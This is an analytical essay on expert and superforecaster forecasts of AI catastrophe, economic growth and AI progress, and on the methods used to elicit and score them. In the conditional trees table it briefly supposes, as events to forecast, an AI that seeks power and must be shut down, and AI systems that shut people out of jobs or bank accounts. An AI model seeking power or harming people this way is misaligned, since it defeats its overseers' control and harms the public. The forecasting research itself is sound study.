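LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included conditional questions about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

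| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, although the increase is less than one percentage point.

These medians limit how much disagreement the pace of progress could cause. If two people accepted both figures for 2100, and one was certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, they would differ by 8 points. Any larger difference would also have to involve disagreement about the consequences of AI.

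LEAP also asked for the chance of an equally large catastrophe from any cause, and the institute divided each expert's figure for AI by that expert's total. The median expert attributed about 30% of the risk this century to AI under slow progress and about 67% under rapid progress. AI's share seems to grow because the experts consider AI more dangerous under rapid progress, not because they consider other causes less dangerous. Under rapid progress, the medians are 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which leaves 5% for other causes. Under slow progress, the median for AI is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, which again leaves about 5%. This is only a rough check, because medians need not subtract or divide the way one expert's figures do.

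Although superforecasters were less worried than experts about some outcomes, they gave the smaller harm event a 70% chance by 2050, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Expecting faster progress probably does not explain their higher figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups usually forecast similar levels of progress, and where they differ, experts tend to expect more. Forecasters can also reach the same forecast for very different reasons. Some saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies far more revenue without more staff.

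The same kind of scenario can be used to forecast good outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts in LEAP's tenth survey forecast 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. The forecasters didn't have to say whether rapid progress would be good, and readers can use their own values to weigh the lower death toll against the higher risk of catastrophe.

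### Growth forecasts that agree until a condition is added

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the pace of AI progress from its consequences, and it covers the American economy. Researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They earned money for their time, and some won prizes for the best written explanations, but nobody earned anything for accuracy.

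Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual economic growth, with the two kinds of AI professional combined as "AI experts".

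| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists' and AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s differ by half a point overall, but by 1.8 points if AI progress is rapid. Most of this disagreement is missing from the overall forecasts because both groups think rapid progress is unlikely.

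### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the disagreement concerned AI progress and how much concerned its effects. Participants had given the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their growth forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of percentiles. They used these curves and each participant's probability of rapid progress to work out what growth that participant must expect if progress is slow or moderate.

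They then pooled everyone's curves. Imagine drawing a single growth figure by lot. First draw a scenario, either rapid or not, using the group's average probabilities. Then draw a forecaster, with better odds for those who think that scenario likely. Finally, draw a growth figure from that forecaster's curve. The variance of such draws, which is their average squared distance from the mean, splits exactly into four parts:

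- forecasters' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario
- forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. When their forecasts are pooled, A has four times B's weight under rapid progress because A considers it four times as likely. Average expected growth is therefore 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, a difference of 5.36 percentage points. Each forecaster's probability of rapid progress is 15 points from their average of 25%, so their disagreement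 about pace contributes 5.36² × 0.15², or about 0.65, to a total variance of about 6.05. This is 11% of the total, while their disagreement about growth within scenarios contributes 3%.

The real economists were very different from A and B. The table breaks down the variance in their forecasts, with both kinds of personal uncertainty added together.

| Forecast | Disagreement about AI progress | Disagreement about its effects | Forecasters' own uncertainty |
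|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 0.3% | 16.1% | 83.6% |
| Growth, 2050 | 0.3% | 19.4% | 80.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 0.2% | 11.6% | 88.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 0.2% | 39.7% | 60.2% |

Karger and colleagues find that, in forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. They present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that people disagree mainly "about the AI, not about the economics".

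The design probably exaggerates the contrast because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, the group's medians. If one thinks slow progress much likelier than moderate and the other thinks the reverse, their forecasts for the combined scenario will differ, and the method will count that difference as disagreement about effects. The exaggeration is probably modest for growth in 2030, since the two medians are only 0.6 percentage points apart.

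Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who both assume the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems, for example if one expects AI to far exceed the description and the other expects it to barely qualify. They judge from the written explanations that this had a limited effect. They also note that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views on AI progress. Cunningham could therefore be right about the most vocal people in the public debate even if he is wrong about economists.

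Opinions about AI progress also vary too little to change a forecast much. In February 2026, LEAP's respondents gave probabilities for the same three scenarios, and the middle half of its experts put the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%. The medians from LEAP's ninth survey imply that moving 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would add only 1.6 points to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

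### Why people disagree within one scenario

As with neutral questions, forecasters who still disagree within one scenario may disagree only about facts. In explaining their forecasts, many of the economists said they expected businesses to take decades to make full use of AI, as they did with electricity, and some pointed to shortages of energy and chips. They also disagreed about how many new jobs would replace the old ones. In LEAP's ninth survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died, and others did not.

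The growth study also measured people's policy preferences separately from their forecasts. In the survey, 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee. Yet the two groups' median forecasts were almost the same, at 2.4% and 2.5% for growth and 62% and 61% for labour force participation in 2030. Economists supported the job guarantee least of the six policies in the survey, even though they expected it to raise participation the most.

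If preferences had strongly influenced the forecasts, the forecasts of groups with such different preferences would probably have differed more. Their similarity is only weak evidence against a strong influence, because the survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that participants may have stayed too close to it. That could have made the groups' forecasts similar regardless of their preferences.

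### Measuring how informative a question is

Researchers could attach almost any condition to a forecast, so they need a way to find the ones that matter. One measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their credence. A question has a high VOI if its answer is uncertain and would change that credence a lot.

The expected change in credence can't serve as the measure, because it is always zero. Lena gives rapid progress an 80% chance. Her credence in catastrophe would rise by 1.6 points if she learned that progress would be rapid, and fall by 6.4 points if she learned that it would be slow. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel.

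McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a measure from information theory instead. It is equivalent to the following calculation, where H is a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

VOI = H(credence now) − average H(credence after learning the answer)

Using natural logarithms, Lena's uncertainty at 8.4% is 0.288. Learning the pace of progress would move her to either 10% or 2%, with an average uncertainty of 0.280, so the VOI is about 0.009. To compare people with different starting points, McCaslin and colleagues divide the VOI by each person's initial uncertainty. By this measure, Lena expects to lose 3% of her uncertainty about the catastrophe. Marcus expects to lose 7% of his, because he thinks rapid progress is unlikely and would learn more if it happened.

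### The conditional trees project

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used VOI to look for early signs of extinction by 2100 with AI as a proximate cause, using the XPT's definition of extinction. Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that would greatly change their estimates and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions would receive $1,000.

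The team turned these ideas into 75 questions and cut the list to 13, mostly using forecasts that took about a minute each. Eight superforecasters skeptical of AI risk then spent around 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts concerned about AI risk answered a random selection. Both groups estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%. The table shows some of the best questions and how much each group expected the answers to reduce its uncertainty about extinction.

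| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge the response ineffective | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030 AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, jobs or housing | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050 developers have to shut down a costly AI that has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070 AI investment is high and signs of safety are poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
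| By 2070 no AI system is both generally capable and aligned (pursuing the goals its developers intend) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters seemed to learn most from whether AI had caused actual harm, while experts put more weight on whether developers had managed to align it. If that pattern is real, a decade without harm might reassure a superforecaster but leave a concerned expert almost as worried as before.

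The samples are too small to establish the pattern, and no difference between questions within either group was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounted for most of the 3.6% in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought the event much more likely and on average would hardly have changed their probability of extinction.

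The comparison with existing questions was more encouraging. For events due by 2030, the project's questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Chance alone would produce such a difference about 2.5% of the time. The platforms had not been trying to find questions with a high VOI, so the project's advantage is unsurprising.

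Conditional forecasts proved difficult even for these participants. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, must give extinction at least a 2% chance overall. Participants often broke this rule at first, and the survey prompted them to revise their answers. Thinking through the conditions may also have changed their beliefs. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction under 16 combinations of four events, and their average overall probability was 0.94%, up from 0.25% earlier. Two people, one of whom went from 1% to 4.2%, accounted for the rise. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or news in the intervening months changed their minds.

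### A condition also carries news

To forecast under a condition, people imagine the kind of world in which it comes true. A world with rapid AI progress may also have more investment, weaker regulation or a fiercer race between countries, and these may account for some of the gap between LEAP's medians of 10% and 2%. Slowing AI down would therefore not necessarily cut the risk by 8 percentage points.

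In the same survey, the median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Nothing that AI developers do in 2029 can affect fraud in 2026, so the experts presumably reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have more capable AI in 2026.

In the conditional trees project, assuming that no capable and aligned AI would exist by 2070 raised the concerned experts' probability of extinction by a factor of 1.5 on average, but lowered the superforecasters' to 0.8 times its original value. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the condition as a sign that nobody would have built such capable AI at all.

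Karger and colleagues face the same difficulty with jobs. Economists expected 55.0% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid AI progress and 59.2% under slow progress, a difference equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs. Karger and colleagues describe this as the effect of moving between scenarios and warn that it isn't a clean estimate of what AI itself would cause.

Policy forecasts are especially easy to misread in this way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will be visibly dangerous. In that case, the government has an 80% chance of restricting it, and the restriction would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If AI seems safe, the government has only a 10% chance of restricting it, and the restriction would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The restriction halves the risk either way. But a forecaster who believes all this should put the risk at 8.0% if the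 government restricts AI and 3.6% if it doesn't, because the government is more likely to restrict AI if it is dangerous. A campaigner against regulation could quote both numbers accurately and still give the false impression that restricting AI raises the risk.

A question writer can reduce the problem by adding the missing fact to the condition, here by asking about restricting AI when it already seems dangerous. Another approach is to ask directly about the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues did this for their six policies, telling participants to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt them. This stops participants from treating a policy's adoption as evidence about those circumstances, but nobody can score the answers simply by waiting, because we will see only what happens with the policy or what happens without it.

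### Loaded scenarios

A scenario's description can reintroduce the value judgments that a neutral outcome definition removes. In the growth study's rapid scenario, AI can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. The scenario could have illustrated the same level of ability with an AI that imitates anyone's voice and empties their bank account. A respondent might well give that AI a higher chance of causing a catastrophe, even though it is no more capable.

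The labels also matter, because "slow" and "rapid" imply a normal speed in between, and respondents may assume that the researchers consider the middle scenario the sensible choice. The median economist gave the moderate scenario exactly 50%, both in the growth study and in LEAP. The economists may have believed this, or the labels may have influenced them. A researcher could test for such an influence by giving half the respondents the same descriptions labelled A, B and C, in random order.

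Three scenarios also have to cover every possible future. Someone who expects AI to stall completely must still choose "slow" as the closest match, so forecasts under slow progress can refer to anything from stagnation to a useful assistant. (The scenario question in LEAP's first survey had a separate defect in its wording.)

### Conditions that never come true

If a condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecasts that depend on it. At most one of the three scenarios will be the best match for 2030, so forecasts made under the other two will go unscored. The economists' average probabilities imply an 86% chance that their forecasts for the rapid scenario will go unscored.

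This also weakens any financial incentive for honesty. The forecaster who believed 8% but said 15% lost only 49 cents on average under the quadratic rule. If the organiser pays only when the condition comes true, which has a 14% chance, the average loss falls to about 7 cents. Someone who wants to make rapid progress sound frightening or harmless then loses almost no money by misreporting.

Even when a condition comes true, researchers can wait a long time for the final outcome. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions based on the institute's project, opened on a public forecasting platform in August 2024 and runs until July 2100. McCaslin and colleagues propose an earlier test. Once the answers to the questions about 2030 are known, researchers can ask the same forecasters again for their probability of extinction and check whether it has changed as much as they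 predicted. A forecaster who predicted a tenfold increase after a warning event, but barely changes their estimate when it happens, either misjudged their own reasoning in 2023 or has since found a reason not to worry.

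## Scored tournaments and panels

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but several tournaments and panels also included questions about events due between 2024 and 2026. Enough of those questions have been resolved to compare how well skeptics and people worried about AI forecast the near future. It is less clear whether the better near-term forecasters are also more reliable about catastrophe.

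### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the rest in nuclear war, biology, climate or long-run risk in general. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described its design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from public annoyance to extinction. The tournament then had four stages:

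1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their numbers.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised again.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

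Participants could earn money in three ways. The organisers set aside funds for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, which reward accuracy on short-run questions under a proper scoring rule. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, so participants earned money by predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. Teammates also voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

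None of these payments applied directly to the XPT's best-known numbers. Participants gave their own probability of extinction by 2100 and separately predicted other people's, and only the predictions earned money. Anyone who wanted to make a point could therefore raise or lower their own probability without losing money. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized". That is true only in that predicting other people's answers may have made participants think harder about their own.

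### The forecasts for AI

Hadshar gives these medians for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for human extinction caused by AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
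| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median for 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the gap isn't due to experts giving higher numbers for every kind of disaster.

Still, a general outlook may play some part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological disasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the data can't separate two possible explanations. Some people may be too gloomy or too cheerful about everything, or people may have reasons to think the risks are connected, for example because AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

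Recruitment probably affected the medians too, though the direction is unclear. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts also stayed away, because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them.

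The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. If superforecasters had given low probabilities because they wanted AI risk to receive less attention, they would probably not have given it the most money, so the $10,000 question provides mild evidence against that motive.

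### Four months of argument

In the first stage, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Karger doesn't think this amounts to much convergence. The change is statistically significant only if each forecast is treated as independent, but participants had spent months reading one another's forecasts. News about AI safety during the tournament might also have reassured the experts. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some experts may have left before an argument could change their minds, although Karger thinks those who left would not have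 changed their forecasts much.

The quality of the arguments varied. In some exchanges, an expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. In better ones, a participant would revise their forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had missed. Karger, who read the exchanges during the tournament, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

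Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved embarrassingly wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

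If values distort beliefs mainly where no score can correct them, extreme forecasts should appear mainly on long-range questions. But honest disagreements can also grow with the length of the forecast. Two economists who expect growth of 2% and 3% a year will differ by about 1% on the size of the economy after one year and by a factor of two after 75. Values could also have distorted the superforecasters' beliefs, since they had no more feedback about 2100 than the experts did and changed their minds even less in percentage points.

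### People who predicted others well

Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower probabilities of disaster. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group on this score with the whole group. For extinction from AI by 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts.

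If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting events, the lower forecasts deserve more weight. Reciprocal scoring has done well on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether it works for forecasts about 2100. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. As a group, superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years, but they were no better at predicting experts.

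The link could also arise without any skill if participants assume that other people agree with them. A participant who believes 0.5% would then predict 0.5% for the superforecasters, close to their median of 0.38%, while one who believes 20% would predict 20% for everyone and be far off for both groups. The first participant would score better without knowing more about AI or about other people. The most worried participants did overestimate everyone else's forecasts, which fits this explanation, so the reciprocal scores are weak evidence about who is right.

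### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those 38 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

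Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
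| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the results as independent. The unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably explains all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

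Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In both fields, experts expected more change than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Hope might have raised the climate forecasts, but so might a mistake about how quickly new machinery gets cheaper, and the two can't be distinguished from a score.

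Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the assumption of no change but not trend extension.

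Accuracy on these questions had almost no relationship with participants' forecasts of disaster. The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The most accurate participants were neither the most nor the least worried. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger had expected this. In 2024 he told Rodriguez and Harris that the third of participants most concerned about AI and the third least concerned had made similar short-run forecasts. When two camps make similar forecasts, the outcome gives little evidence about which camp is right. If concerned participants give an event a 24% chance, skeptics give it 20%, and it happens, someone who had trusted both camps equally should favour the concerned camp by only 1.2 to 1.

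### The olympiad medal

The olympiad question did produce large differences. The median XPT expert expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worry about AI, had already disagreed publicly about this medal, staking their reputations but no money. By early 2022 Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly gradual progress, had put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 8%. Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps, had put it above 16%.

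Yudkowsky won, but the result doesn't justify a large change of mind. If Christiano's probability was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so somebody who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Both men thought the medal would probably not come in time. Under the quadratic rule with a top reward of $100, Yudkowsky would have earned about $29 and Christiano about $15, while anyone who had said 50% would have earned $75.

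This credit carries over to forecasts of extinction only as far as the forecasts rest on the same beliefs. Yudkowsky's belief in sudden jumps is one of his reasons for expecting disaster, so the medal slightly supports that step of his argument. It is not evidence about whether an AI that can win medals would want to harm anyone, or whether people could stop it.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP is newer than the XPT, and most of its questions are still open. On those that can already be checked, AI has again moved faster than the typical expert expected. In 2025 LEAP's organisers asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The median expert said 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

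This doesn't show that the median expert reasoned badly, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Experts also disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The proof supports the higher forecasts, regardless of what the experts who made them think about catastrophe.

LEAP also asked about a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's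 forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

LEAP's panelists seem to be adjusting their long-range forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the level experts expected AI to reach on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 rose by 0.20, and the level superforecasters expected rose by 0.39. The share of experts who considered a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Near-term surprises may therefore influence forecasts 14 years ahead, although the surveys don't isolate the cause. Three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

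### Accurate forecasts from worried people

If fear of AI made people exaggerate everything about it, worried forecasters should also overestimate AI on ordinary questions. A 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, gives some evidence. Its 421 respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had heard of the survey through the website's newsletter or X posts.

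The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That is about twice the share who gave at least 10% in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
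|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
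| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. On revenue, even these enthusiasts guessed barely half of the real figure. (The starting value was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a corrected one would have explained only a small part of the error.)

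The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Although the respondents had a strong fear of AI, they had underestimated how soon OpenAI would raise the weapons rating. Some had doubted that models would soon give useful help to people with little training, and others thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report the danger.

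They did overestimate how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who considered technology the country's biggest problem to grow about fivefold, and it grew by about half. This resembles the XPT finding that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's worry. The error may also have a simpler explanation, since a respondent who expects a small number may just write 1% or 2%.

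The survey is good evidence that a person can fear AI and still forecast its near-term progress well. It can't show that worried people forecast better than skeptics, because few skeptics took part. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results did little to settle even the disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

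### The 23% that wasn't a probability

In LEAP's first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in December 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

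The LEAP survey asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress. The report's main text instead presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote implied that they were the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the problem, and a blogger called titotal worked out its consequences.

An imaginary expert shows why this matters. She gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and her best answer is different for each question.

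| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% |

For the middle row, titotal supposes that she trusts the panel, but not completely. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her answer should be 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or about 36%. If she thought the panel had a 10% chance of getting it wrong in either case, her answer would be 28%.

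For the last row, suppose the panel has 57 members. She expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. On average that is 23% × 49 + 77% × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. LEAP penalises the squared error, so the average is her best answer. If it penalised the plain distance instead, she should name the likelier of the two results, which is 13 people, or 23%. (The figures in titotal's post are slightly lower, at 20 and 11 people.)

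Working backwards is harder still. Take an expert who answers 23% to the question about shares:

- If she expects the same votes as the expert above, she must think rapid progress has almost no chance, because 13 of the 57 panelists would choose "rapid" even without it.
- If she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, she gives rapid progress a 23% chance.
- If she expects only half the panel to recognise rapid progress, and nobody to choose it otherwise, she gives it 46%.

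Nobody can recover her credence without knowing what she thinks of the panel.

Many respondents probably never made such calculations. The question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said that he had misread it. If most people thought it asked for the chance of rapid progress, the institute's first description of the 23% would have been roughly right by luck. But we can't tell from the answers who misread the question.

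Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario had robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on the platform Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until about 2032. A slow scenario this advanced may have raised everyone's expectations.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP's panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it also defended asking about the panel's votes, which anyone can count. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so forecasts of the scenarios themselves could never be scored.

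Karger also imagines a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what he thinks would yield only this fixed opinion, but he would still provide useful information if asked to predict his peers' answers and rewarded for being right. The same would be true of a panelist whose values lead them to say "rapid" to raise alarm or "slow" to prevent regulation.

In reply, titotal points out that one number can't separate a forecaster's own view from their expectations about the panel. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel entirely, or from someone who thinks panelists vote at random. The post recommends asking each expert for both their own probability and a prediction of the panel's vote. The XPT did this for extinction, which lets readers compare what experts believe with what they expect others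 to say. However, only the prediction of the vote can be scored, so experts still aren't rewarded for reporting their own probability honestly.

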